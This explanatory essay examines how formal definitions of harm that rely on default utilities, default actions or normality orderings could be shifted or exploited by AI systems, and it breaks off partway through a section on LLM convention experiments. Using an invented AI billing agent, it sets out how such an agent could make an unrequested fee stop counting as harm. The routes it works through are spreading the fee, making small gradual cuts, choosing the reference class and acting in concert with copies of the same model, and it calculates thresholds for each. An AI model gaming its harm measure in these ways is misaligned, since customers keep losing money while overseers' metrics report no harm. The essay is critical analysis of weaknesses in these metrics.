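# How an AI could shift or exploit the norms that excuse it from harm

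## What is a verdict of harm that depends on what is normal?

In moral philosophy, law and computer science, a definition of harm is a test for whether an act or event has harmed a particular person. Under the most widely accepted definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Some recent definitions, several of them intended for artificial intelligence (AI), add a standard of what is normal. Under some of these, an outcome is harmful only if it leaves the person below the level of well-being that is normal in the situation. Under others, an act is harmful only by comparison with what the agent would normally have done.

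The standard is useful because, under the bare comparison, some cases count as harm that hardly anyone would call harm. But it also makes the verdict depend on customs, expectations and rules, which can change while the injury stays the same. An AI system that deals with millions of people might change these norms itself, or act where other people's conduct has already changed them.

Interest in a precise definition of harm comes partly from regulation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. They argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack people's informal understanding of harm. Philosophers had not agreed on one. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it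 with other notions. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a measure of harm into an algorithm's objective. The algorithm maximizes a person's utility minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. All else equal, whatever lowers the measured harm raises the algorithm's score. A verdict of harm is the answer, under a given definition, to whether a particular act harmed a particular person and how much. It can therefore matter both to a court judging a past act and to a machine choosing what to do.

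### Causal models and causes

All of these definitions start from a causal model, a mathematical description of a situation. It consists of variables, each with a list of possible values, and equations that determine some variables from others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. In the same way, M records whether an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF records whether the forest burns. If either lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, M).

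The equations run in one direction, like assignment statements in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike. Factors outside the model, such as the weather that causes the lightning, supply the starting values. Together these factors form the context, and in a model without loops the context determines the value of every variable.

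Such a model is causal because it shows the effect of an intervention. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value, leaving the other equations alone and recomputing. Suppose that lightning has struck and the arsonist has dropped the match. Setting M to 0 prevents the fire in the wet-wood model, but in the other model the forest still burns because of the lightning.

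A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. To test for one in a model, we intervene to remove the event and check whether the outcome still happens. Halpern and Hitchcock trace the idea to Hume and describe the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where one person sues another over an injury. The test goes wrong when a second threat would have caused the same outcome without the first. In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, but it is not a but-for cause of his death, because the cannonball would have killed him without it.

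Beckers and colleagues therefore use the broader notion of an actual cause, which is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome, as judged within a causal model. Their version, adapted from earlier work by Halpern, is contrastive. An act x rather than an alternative x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than outcome o′ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: x and o both actually happened.
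- AC2: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at the values they actually had and switches x to x′, the outcome is o′ and not o.
- AC3: x has no superfluous parts, so that no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

AC2 is the main condition, and AC3 only removes irrelevant details from a cause, such as a sneeze that accompanied the dropping of the match. If the set of other variables is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. In Batman's case the set has one member, a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, and its value is "no" because he was already dead. If we hold that value fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death. Joint causes, where each of several acts would have been enough by itself, are harder for the definition to handle.

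### The default utility

A good account of causation is not enough for a good account of harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, and Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin's not having them, so the counterfactual comparative account counts this as harm. Most people would say Batman only failed to benefit Robin.

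Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Each outcome o has a utility u(o), a number for how well off it leaves the person. An act x that led to outcome o harmed the person if H1 and H2 hold, and strictly harmed the person if H3 also holds.

- H1: the outcome lies below the default, so that u(o) < d.
- H2: there is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.
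- H3: the outcome that would really have followed from x′ is no worse for the person than o.

Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin's utility without them. H1 then fails and there is no harm. Next they change the background so that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been a reliable caddy for years, and Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs at the start of every past season. With that history, the default plausibly includes the clubs, in which case Batman harms Robin by keeping them.

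The waiter's tip has the same structure. A diner considers leaving a tip but decides not to. In the United States, where a waiter's income depends on tips and diners almost always leave one, Beckers and colleagues take the default to be the utility of receiving a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they take the default to be the utility of going without, so there is no harm. The equations are the same in both places, and the utilities can be the same too, so the verdicts differ only because the defaults do. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a feature and offer no general recipe for choosing the default, because they think reasonable people may disagree about it.

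Under H2, an outcome below the default is not enough for harm. For some diseases, surgery brings only temporary relief. If the default is full health, a successful operation still leaves the patient below it, but no available alternative would have been better, and it would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed the patient.

H3 matters in fewer cases. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him, and 0 if he suffers the worse injury from a collision, and that the default is 1. H1 holds. H2 also holds, because if we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle, Bob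 is unhurt. H3 fails, because if the car had actually stayed on course, Bob's utility would have been 0. The car therefore harmed Bob without strictly harming him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob may reply that the model omits a third option, alerting him. If the model includes that option, and we grant his claim that he could have steered clear, the harm is strict. A verdict thus depends on the alternatives in the model as well as on the default.

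For the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take the default utility or the utility of the contrast outcome o′, whichever is lower, and subtract the actual utility:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The amount of harm is zero if the difference is negative or the act did not cause the outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the amount is the largest figure among them. The measure leaves out H3, on the view that it seldom makes a difference.

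The worked example is again a tip. Alice's bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5, and the restaurant accepts only cash tips. If she leaves all of it, she does no harm, because she had nothing better to offer. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With $30 she could raise the waiter's utility to 0.3, but any tip of $20 or more brings the harm to zero. If she had $30 and left $5, the formula would give 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. However much better the alternative would have been, the harm cannot exceed the default minus the affected person's actual utility.

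The default can vary for the same person. In another of their examples, a doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate, which usually brings a full cure (utility 1) but has a small probability p of killing the patient (utility 0). If the patient regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, the default is 1, the medication does a harm of 0.5, and surgery has an expected harm of p. If the patient has taken the medication for some time and grown used to it, Beckers and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable default. The medication then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so a doctor who wants to minimize harm switches from surgery to medication, even though the patient's condition and prospects haven't changed.

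### The default action

Richens and colleagues attach the standard to acts. Their default action is the act with which one compares what the agent actually did. Where nothing is uncertain, their measure comes to this:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

When the outcome of the default action is uncertain, they take the expected value of that quantity, given what one has observed. In their version of the golf-club story, Alice keeps the clubs and Bob goes without. Alice has no obligation to give them away, so the default action is to keep them. Her action matches the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default action is to hand them over. If having the clubs has a utility of 1 and not having them has a utility of 0, the harm to Bob is 1.

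The two kinds of default often lead to the same verdict, but they can differ. Suppose that Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Batman, unaware of her plan, keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is still to keep the clubs, so Batman has failed to benefit Robin but has not harmed him. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is what Robin would have with no clubs but with his property intact. The robbery leaves him below that level, and Batman's decision is a cause of the robbery, so Batman has harmed him. They do not mean this as a reproach, because they use "harm" in a morally neutral sense in which a forest fire can harm someone too. Richens and colleagues choose their default in this case by what Alice, or Batman, owed to the other person. Much of the disagreement is over whether "harm" should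 have the neutral meaning or one that depends on what was owed.

The two groups also disagree over a medical example. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, yet doctors prefer the first. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured and consider every available alternative, which puts the harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats no one harms no one. This is a serious objection to using that default in every case, but a weaker objection to the method, because Richens and colleagues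 allow the default to vary with the question. They say that a doctor's neglect of a duty to treat should be compared with the treatment that clinical guidelines require.

This freedom becomes a problem when a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero because the doctor followed them, a result that Beckers and colleagues reject. Richens and colleagues reply that measuring the harm of the medicine requires a different baseline, no treatment. They leave the choice of baseline to the practitioner, as in a clinical trial, where someone must decide what the control group receives. Beckers and colleagues answer that a default has little point if any act may serve as one.

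### The normality ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock bring in normality earlier, in the judgment of what caused what. In their best-known example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbor does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. Then D = H × (1 − W), and both the heat and the failure to water are but-for causes. Philosophers agree on this but disagree about whether the neighbor caused the deaths. Some deny that an omission can ever be a cause. Others hold that omissions are causes like any other, which makes every other neighbor who didn't water the flowers a cause as well. A third group gives omissions a secondary status, and a fourth says the answer depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers.

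Equations alone cannot represent this disagreement, since they are the same for everyone. Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A possible world here is an assignment of a value to each variable that the model is meant to explain, for instance hot weather, no watering and dead flowers. Of any two worlds, one may be more normal than the other, or they may be equally normal or incomparable. Two worlds are incomparable if whoever does the ranking will neither place one above the other nor call them equal.

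The ordering affects causal verdicts by limiting which witnesses count. A witness is an altered world in which neither the candidate cause nor the outcome occurs, and which shows that the candidate is a cause. For the neighbor's omission, the witness is the world in which the weather is hot, the neighbor waters the flowers and they survive. Halpern and Hitchcock count a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. If this neighbor normally doesn't water the flowers, the witness is less normal than the actual world, so the omission is not a cause. If the neighbor had promised to water them, the witness is at least as normal, so the omission is a cause. The ordering also allows degrees of causation, because one can rank causes of the same outcome by how normal their best witnesses are.

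A witness has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so one that is incomparable with it fails too. Halpern and Hitchcock rely on this in a story about an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Their account builds on an older definition of actual cause, which allows one to set other variables to values they did not have. Under that definition the antidote is a cause of survival, and the witness is a world with poison, no antidote and a dead victim. Poison and antidote are both unusual in coffee, so the actual world is less typical than the witness in having the antidote and more typical in lacking the poison. Nothing settles which difference matters more, so the two worlds are incomparable and the witness does not count. The antidote is therefore not a cause, which is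 what most people would say. But this also means that someone can deny that an act was a cause by showing that the alternative cannot be ranked against what happened, without having to show that it was abnormal.

Beckers and colleagues mention that definitions of causation may need a normative element of this kind but set the issue aside, so their account of harm contains a default utility but no ordering. They also note that most of what they say would carry over to other definitions of actual cause. One could therefore put the witness rule inside H2, and a verdict of harm would then depend on normality through both the default utility and the ordering.

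### What people usually do and what they ought to do

The word "normal" has at least two senses. In the statistical sense, it means what usually happens or what most people do, and a default set this way is a statistical default. In the prescriptive sense, it means what a rule requires. Halpern and Hitchcock include moral rules, laws and institutional policies in this sense, along with standards for how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. A prescriptive default is one set by a moral, legal or institutional rule.

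The examples draw on both senses of "normal" without always separating them. The golfer's caddy can expect clubs because they have come every season, which is mainly a statistical reason. The customer who has paid in advance can expect them because the shop owes them, and it would owe them even if it cheated most of its customers. The American tip involves both senses, since diners nearly always leave one and most of them think they should. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) deliberately leave the word ambiguous because they conjecture that both senses affect causal judgments in roughly similar ways. They also see a danger in conflating the two. *Graded Causation and Defaults* gives the example of schools that once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if everyone had a duty to do what most people did.

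The distinction probably matters a great deal when a harmful practice spreads, because a practice can become usual without becoming permissible. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a small version of this problem with Halpern and Hitchcock. Suppose the homeowner asked the neighbor to water the flowers, but everyone knows the neighbor is unreliable. Could a person escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence? Their hunch is that the neighbor may be no less culpable, but that people may see the neighbor as less of a cause and assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for relying on such a person. They leave the right ordering for this case to further experiments and argument.

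They also defend using norms in a theory of causation against the charge that this makes causation subjective. They argue that the equations describe objective dependencies, which one could in principle test by intervening, and that only the further judgment about actual causes draws on norms. They add that the ordering is not arbitrary, since a lawyer who relied on one would have to give reasons for it. This is a fair defense, but under the theory two people can still agree on every physical and financial fact of a case and reach opposite verdicts.

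### A fee nobody requested

An invented example helps to compare the definitions. A company uses an AI agent to manage its customers' bills, and the agent adds a fee to a customer's account for something the customer never requested. The customer's utility is 1 without the fee and 0.6 with it. The model has only two variables, whether the agent adds the fee and whether the customer pays it, and the customer pays the fee exactly when the agent adds it. In the first version of the example, no other company or program would have charged the customer if the agent had not.

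With a default utility of 1, H1 holds because 0.6 is below 1. H2 holds because the fee is a but-for cause of the lower utility, and H3 holds because the account without the fee is better for the customer. The amount of harm is min(1, 1) − 0.6 = 0.4. If the default action is to leave the account alone, the measure of Richens and colleagues also gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If a world without the fee is at least as normal as the actual one, that world is a valid witness, and the agent's act is an actual cause of the loss. The table compares these starting points with others that would clear the agent.

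| Where normality enters | The fee is a harm of 0.4 if | The fee is no harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | the default is 1 | the default is 0.6 or lower |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | the default is to leave the account alone | the default is to add the fee |
| Normality ordering (Halpern and Hitchcock), used inside H2 with a default utility of 1 | the world without the fee is at least as normal as the actual world | the world without the fee is less normal than the actual world, or incomparable with it |

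The damage is the 0.4 difference in utility between an account with the fee and one without it, and it is the same in every cell of the table. An agent escapes the verdict when the verdict changes but the damage does not. In this example, the customer is still at 0.6 because of an unrequested fee, but the definition now yields no harm, or harm of less than 0.4. The escape would be partial with a default utility of 0.8, because the measured harm would be 0.2, half the damage. An agent may also escape without intending to, because others have moved the standard. Whether the spread of such fees would lower the default is a separate question.

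Three other changes can look like an escape from the verdict of harm but are different. If the agent halves the fee and the customer's utility rises to 0.8, the verdict is milder because the damage is smaller. If the fee comes to pay for something the customer values, the customer's utility with the fee is no longer 0.6. If the agent hides the fee in a long invoice, the customer may never complain, but anyone who applies the definition to the true facts will still find a harm of 0.4. Escaping the verdict of harm also doesn't remove every kind of responsibility. Because Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, an agent could cause zero harm under their definition while the company that runs it is still in breach of its contract with the customer.

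## Does a harmful act stop counting as harm once it is common?

With a statistical default, the harm that the definitions measure falls as a harmful practice spreads, although the injury to each person stays the same. How far it falls depends on details the definitions leave open. Take again the fee that lowers a customer's utility from 1 to 0.6, and let p be the share of accounts that carry it. A customer can normally expect a utility of 1 when p is small but only about 0.6 when p is close to 1, so a customer who pays the fee then hardly falls short of the normal level.

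None of the definitions requires a statistical default. Strictly speaking, Beckers and colleagues want a function that assigns a default utility to each context, but they offer no general recipe for choosing one and know of no earlier discussion of how to do so sensibly. Recent work also leaves the choice of default open. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which studies harm that reaches a person through several causal pathways, treats the baseline as a normative choice for practitioners to make with domain experts, the people affected and ethics reviewers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an AI system's prediction if releasing it would make a harmful event too much more likely than if the system stayed silent. For a system that acts as well as predicts, someone must still supply a cautious default action. Common practice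 is a tempting default because a designer can estimate it from data.

### The average as the default

Suppose the default utility is the average over all accounts. A share p of customers are at 0.6 and the rest are at 1, so the default is 1 − 0.4p. An account without the fee has a utility of 1, which is never below that average, so the formula of Beckers and colleagues compares the charged customer with the default:

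harm per charged account = (1 − 0.4p) − 0.6 = 0.4(1 − p)

The harm is 0.38 when 5% of accounts carry the fee, 0.20 at 50% and 0.04 at 90%. The amount shrinks, but the definition still classes the fee as a harm until every account carries it, because until then a charged customer is below the average.

Beckers and colleagues say the most straightforward way to measure harm to a society is to sum the harm to individuals. The average measured harm across all accounts, charged or not, is 0.4p(1 − p). It rises until half the accounts carry the fee and then falls, while the true loss, 0.4p, keeps rising. The table gives totals for 1,000 accounts. Its last column uses the most common outcome as the default instead of the average outcome.

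| Share of accounts with the fee | True loss | Measured harm, average as default | Measured harm, most common outcome as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 25% | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 or 0 (a tie) |
| 75% | 300 | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 360 | 36 | 0 |

Once more than half of customers pay the fee, new fees reduce the total measured harm. If the share goes from 60% to 70%, another 100 customers pay and the true loss rises from 240 to 280, but the measured harm falls from 96 to 84. Each new fee adds a little measured harm but lowers the default for everyone who was already paying. If an agent wants to minimize total measured harm but cannot remove the fees that 60% of customers already pay, its best move is to charge the other 40% as well, which brings the total to zero.

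The same default makes restraint count as a benefit. Beckers and colleagues define benefit the same way as harm, except that the outcome is above the default instead of below it. If the average is the default for both, a customer without the fee is 0.4p above it. So when 90% of accounts carry the fee, an agent that leaves an account alone gives the customer a benefit of 0.36.

Their fairness provision does not fix this. It adds a penalty to the total if a policy harms some identifiable group disproportionately, meaning that the group's average harm exceeds the whole population's by more than a set margin. Modelers must list the groups in advance. Suppose the charged customers are listed and the margin is 0.1. The gap between their average harm and everyone's is 0.4(1 − p)², which is 0.361 when 5% pay and exactly 0.1 when half do, so the penalty no longer applies once half pay. This is reasonable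 for a fairness rule, since a burden that almost everyone bears doesn't single anyone out, but it means that the penalty disappears just as the practice becomes dominant.

### The most common outcome as the default

Halpern and Hitchcock describe what is statistically normal as the mode (the most common value) or the mean (the average), or something close to it. The choice matters a great deal in the fee example. With the mode, the default stays at 1 until half the accounts carry the fee, then drops to 0.6. A charged customer is then at the default, so H1 fails and the measured harm is zero. In 1,000 accounts, the measured harm falls from 196 with 490 fees to zero with 510, although the true loss rises to 204.

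Each statistic has a drawback. When half the accounts carry the fee, the average utility is 0.8, which no customer has, so it is an odd measure of what customers normally get. The mode describes what usually happens, but charging the fee to twenty more accounts in a thousand can reduce the measured harm to zero. A designer might choose a stricter default, such as the utility that the best-served tenth of customers reach, but this would only delay the point at which the measured harm disappears. The default would stay at 1 until the fee covered more than 90% of accounts, then drop to 0.6.

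### The default action and the normality ordering

Richens and colleagues' measure responds in much the same way as the fee becomes more common. If the default action is whatever agents most often do, it changes from leaving the account alone to adding the fee once p passes one half, and the harm drops from 0.4 to zero. The default can also be random, for example a policy that adds the fee with probability p to match practice. Under that default, a charged customer would have had a utility of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0.6 otherwise, so the expected harm is 0.4(1 − p), the same as when using the average default utility.

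How much this would change an agent's behavior depends on its objective. An agent with the objective that Richens and colleagues propose, the customer's utility minus λ times the harm, would never add the fee, however common it became, because the fee still lowers the customer's utility by 0.4. But suppose a company sets its agent to maximize revenue minus λ times the measured harm, and each fee is worth 0.2 to the company on the same scale. The agent adds the fee once 0.4λ(1 − p) falls below 0.2. With λ = 1 that happens when p passes 50%, with λ = 2 at 75%, and with λ = 10 at 95%. A larger λ raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. Whether AI systems could make a practice that common is a separate, empirical question.

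The normality ordering produces a sharper change. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rough guidelines, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none takes a less typical one. They also assume that effects typically follow from their causes as the equations describe. In the fee model, the customer's payment follows from the agent's act, so the ordering depends only on how typical the act is. While fewer than half the accounts carry the fee, not adding it is typical, and the world without the fee is a valid witness. Once more than half carry it, that world is less normal than the actual one and is no longer a valid witness, so the fee is not an actual cause of the loss. If H2 includes the ordering, there is then no harm, even if the default utility is still 1.

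Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case with this structure, in which a match starts a fire. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, but people take oxygen for granted and call only the match a cause. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen counts as a cause too. A fee that everyone charges is like the oxygen in ordinary air. An anonymous referee worried that, on this account, a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical.

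They answer that the equations still record every dependence, while judgments of actual causation are selective for good reason. They cite a suggestion by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that these judgments pick out suitable targets for corrective action. This makes sense for oxygen, since nobody can prevent forest fires by removing the air. It doesn't fit the fee, because canceling one fee gives one customer back the full 0.4, however many other people are still paying. The act therefore remains a good target for correction after it has become typical.

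In an older version of the theory, changing what is typical for one person can change whether another person's act counts as a cause. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes a plot in which Assistant puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and Buddy then adds poison, so that Assistant appears to have foiled a murder. Under the normality assumptions that the story suggests, the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern notes that it would be a cause if Buddy were a more typical assassin.

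Part of the trouble may come from putting statistical and prescriptive normality into a single ranking. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticizes Halpern and Hitchcock for doing this after stressing the difference between the two. It represents statistical normality with probabilities and adds norms separately. If the two are kept separate, the fee becoming more common would not by itself change a norm against charging customers for things they never requested.

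### A slow decline

So far each account has been charged either the full fee or nothing, but an agent could also lower everyone's utility a little at a time. A later part of Beckers and colleagues' *Quantifying Harm* replaces the single default with an interval in which outcomes count as neither harm nor benefit. If guests at a child's birthday normally bring a present worth $15 to $20, anything in that range is neutral, and only a cheaper present or none harms the child. Some tolerance is sensible, because otherwise every trivial shortfall would be a harm.

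Now suppose the default follows last month's practice, and the lower end of the interval is 0.05 below it. An agent adds a small charge to every account, which lowers each customer's utility from 1 to 0.95. This equals the lower end of the interval, so H1 fails and there is no harm. The next month the lower end is 0.90, and the agent lowers utility to 0.90. After eight such steps every customer is at 0.6, the same level that the original fee produced, and no step has counted as harm under the definition.

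The size of each cut matters because the tolerance applies to each cut separately. A single cut of 0.4 counts as a harm of 0.35. Two cuts of 0.2 count as a total of 0.30, four cuts of 0.1 as 0.20, and eight cuts of 0.05 as nothing. Without the tolerance, the eight cuts would count as the full 0.4. Gradual cuts therefore avoid counting as harm only if the default moves and small shortfalls are tolerated.

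A charge that stays in place also stops counting as harm once the default moves to include it. Suppose every customer starts paying the full fee in January and pays it each month for a year. Each loses 0.4 a month, or 4.8 in all. If the default follows the previous month, with the same tolerance, only January's loss counts, and the year's measured harm is 0.35. If the default changes only at the end of the year, all twelve months count, and the total is 4.2.

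Updating the default more slowly protects less than this comparison suggests, because an agent can slow down too. Suppose the default moves only a tenth of the way toward current practice each month. If utility falls by s a month, the gap between the default and practice approaches 10s. A monthly decline of 0.005 keeps that gap within the 0.05 tolerance, so utility can still fall from 1 to 0.6 without any measured harm, though over 80 months instead of eight. A default that never moved would prevent this but would have other difficulties.

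There is some evidence that people's own standards shift with their surroundings. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and others in which participants chose differently between monetary options with identical probabilities, depending on whether the options came in a low-value or a high-value context. The experimenters had told them that the context did not affect the odds. Rigoli and others explain the result by a change in the participants' utility function, while Beckers and colleagues think a change in the default would explain it equally well. The two explanations have very different consequences for a fee that is becoming common. If only the default falls, customers lose as much as before, but the fee no longer counts as harm. If customers' utility adapts, the fee harms them less, and a lower estimate of harm is correct.

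### Risks that people are used to

Familiarity can lower measured harm even when the default does not change. Beckers and colleagues describe a manufacturer choosing a speed for its driverless cars. At the speed limit, the chance of a fatal accident on a trip is one in a million. At 80% of the limit, the chance is half that, but the trip takes slightly longer. They set the utility of a fast, safe trip at 1, a slower safe trip at 0.9 and death at minus one million, with a default of 1. Driving at the limit then has an expected harm of about 0.5, and driving more slowly about 0.1. Yet most people drive at the limit and would prefer a car that does too.

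To match the preference for the faster car, Beckers and colleagues replace the true probabilities with a weighting function. If the function sets a chance of one in two million to zero, driving at the speed limit has no weighted harm, and the faster car ranks higher. They think people discount such risks because everyday experience seems to show that driving is safe. People may give too much weight to a new danger with the same probability, such as poisonous gas in a city. Beckers and colleagues also suspect that the discount may reflect a value judgment, since people accept higher risks from activities they regard as part of a normal life.

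This is plausible for driving, since drivers benefit from taking the risk. But it gives a harmful practice another way to avoid being counted as harmful. If a practice rarely does serious damage and people encounter it every day, a designer who copies the weights people give to risks could set its risk to zero. The practice would then do no measured harm, even if the default were full health and the deaths it caused were easy to count.

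### Whose practice counts

What is usual depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted. Suppose one company manages 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts in a market. Its agent adds the fee to 9,000 of them, and nobody else charges it. Across the whole market, 9% of accounts carry the fee, so with the average as the default, each charge does a harm of 0.364. Among the company's own customers, 90% pay the fee, and the harm is 0.04. The harm is about nine times greater with the first reference class than with the second, although the fee and the statistic are the same.

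One safeguard is to leave an agent's own acts out of the count, so that it cannot set the standard by which it is judged. In this market the fee would then have a frequency of zero and do the full harm of 0.4. The rule can matter even more when the default is the most common outcome. Suppose the other companies charge 48% of their 90,000 customers. Adding the 9,000 accounts the agent charged raises the market share to 52.2%, which makes the fee normal and the harm zero. Without those accounts, the share is 48% and the harm is 0.4.

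The safeguard works only against an agent that acts alone. If ten companies of equal size each charge 90% of their customers, each can leave out its own accounts and still point to a rate of 90% among the others. Leaving out all ten would solve this, but there would be no practice left to measure. It is also unclear what counts as one agent when several companies run copies of the same AI system.

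Another possible reference class is the affected person's own past. Beckers and colleagues use something like it in a case of forced organ donation. A hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, to save five patients with his organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This default counts a sudden loss as harm. But for a customer who already pays the fee, the current state is 0.6, so another month of the same charge does not count as harm. Beckers and colleagues' lower default for the patient who has grown used to a medication works the same way, but the medication keeps the patient stable, while the fee gives the customer nothing.

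Such disputes could arise over medical AI. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumor. The patient dies, and both sides agree that a human reader would probably have prevented the death. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a disagreement over the default. If the system replaced human readers everywhere, a statistical default would favor the hospital, because current practice would no longer include patients diagnosed by doctors.

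### A reputation for negligence

The reference class can even be a single person's habits. Livengood asks whether a neighbor who was asked to water the flowers could escape responsibility through a reputation for negligence. The neighbor's omission counts as a cause of the flowers' death only if the world with watering is at least as normal as the actual one. If only the neighbor's habits count, not watering is typical, so the world with watering is less normal and the omission is not a cause. If only the request counts, watering is the norm and the omission is a cause. If both count and neither outweighs the other, the world with watering is more normal in one respect and less normal in another, so the two worlds cannot be ranked. The condition is not met in that case either, and the neighbor still escapes responsibility.

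This is more lenient than Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch that the neighbor remains a cause but shares that role with the homeowner. Their theory gives that result only if the world in which the neighbor waters ranks at least as high as the actual world, but below a world in which the homeowner chose someone better. The neighbor's omission would then be a cause, but a lesser one than the homeowner's choice. By the same reasoning, a company notorious for surprise fees could shift part of the causal responsibility to customers who signed up anyway.

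Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, distinguish what is typical of a population from what is typical of one agent. If 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during breaks and the rest almost always do, a smoker's cigarette is unusual for the group but usual for the smoker. They predicted that the group's habits would make little difference to whom people called the cause of a bad outcome. They also predicted that an agent's own bad habits would make people more inclined to blame that agent's act, because someone who jaywalks every day has done more to make an accident likely than someone who does it once. They tested both predictions in an experiment using a story about a receptionist who runs out of pens, and the results agreed with them.

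Other findings point the opposite way. When two agents jointly cause an outcome, people attribute more of it to the one who has seldom acted that way before, a finding that *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021) describes as prominent. Whether people and courts accept common practice as an excuse is a wider question. But if Sytsma and colleagues are right about habits, a definition that uses the agent's own record as the reference class would clear repeat offenders in the cases where people hold their record against them.

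## Could AI systems make a practice common enough to move the standard?

AI systems could make a practice common in three ways. Copies of one model may handle so much of the work in a field that their conduct largely determines what is usual there. Agents may copy one another, so a few change what the rest do. People may also start doing what AI systems do or suggest. Researchers have shown that a few agents can overturn a convention in a population of language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents. There is much weaker evidence that harmful practices spread in the same way.

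### Copies of one model

Copies of a model often act alike without communicating, because they share training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents pick letters as names. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A", even before they had seen another agent's choice.

If copies of a model had a similar tendency to add a fee, the fee could become usual without any agent imitating another. Suppose ten companies each manage 6% of the accounts in a market, all use agents built on the same model, and every agent adds the fee. Then 60% of accounts carry it, which makes it the most common outcome. Leaving one company's accounts out of the count barely changes this figure. To remove the model's effect, whoever does the counting would have to leave out every account the model handles,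 which requires knowing which companies use it.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans* mentions a rental platform whose AI pricing tool led to accusations of unlawful price-fixing, and German petrol stations whose algorithms seemed to adjust prices in step with competitors'. Sellers who use the same software might well charge similar prices, but different algorithms can also arrive at similar prices by reacting to each other. Neither example shows how much of the market a single model handled.

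### Agents that copy one another

If agents copy one another, a company needs far less than half of a market to make a practice common. Ashery and colleagues tested this kind of spread with the naming game, which researchers had already used with people. The game pairs two agents at random, usually from a population of 24, and each picks a name from a list of ten letters. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions. The instructions do not mention a wider population, and agents earn no points for agreement across it.

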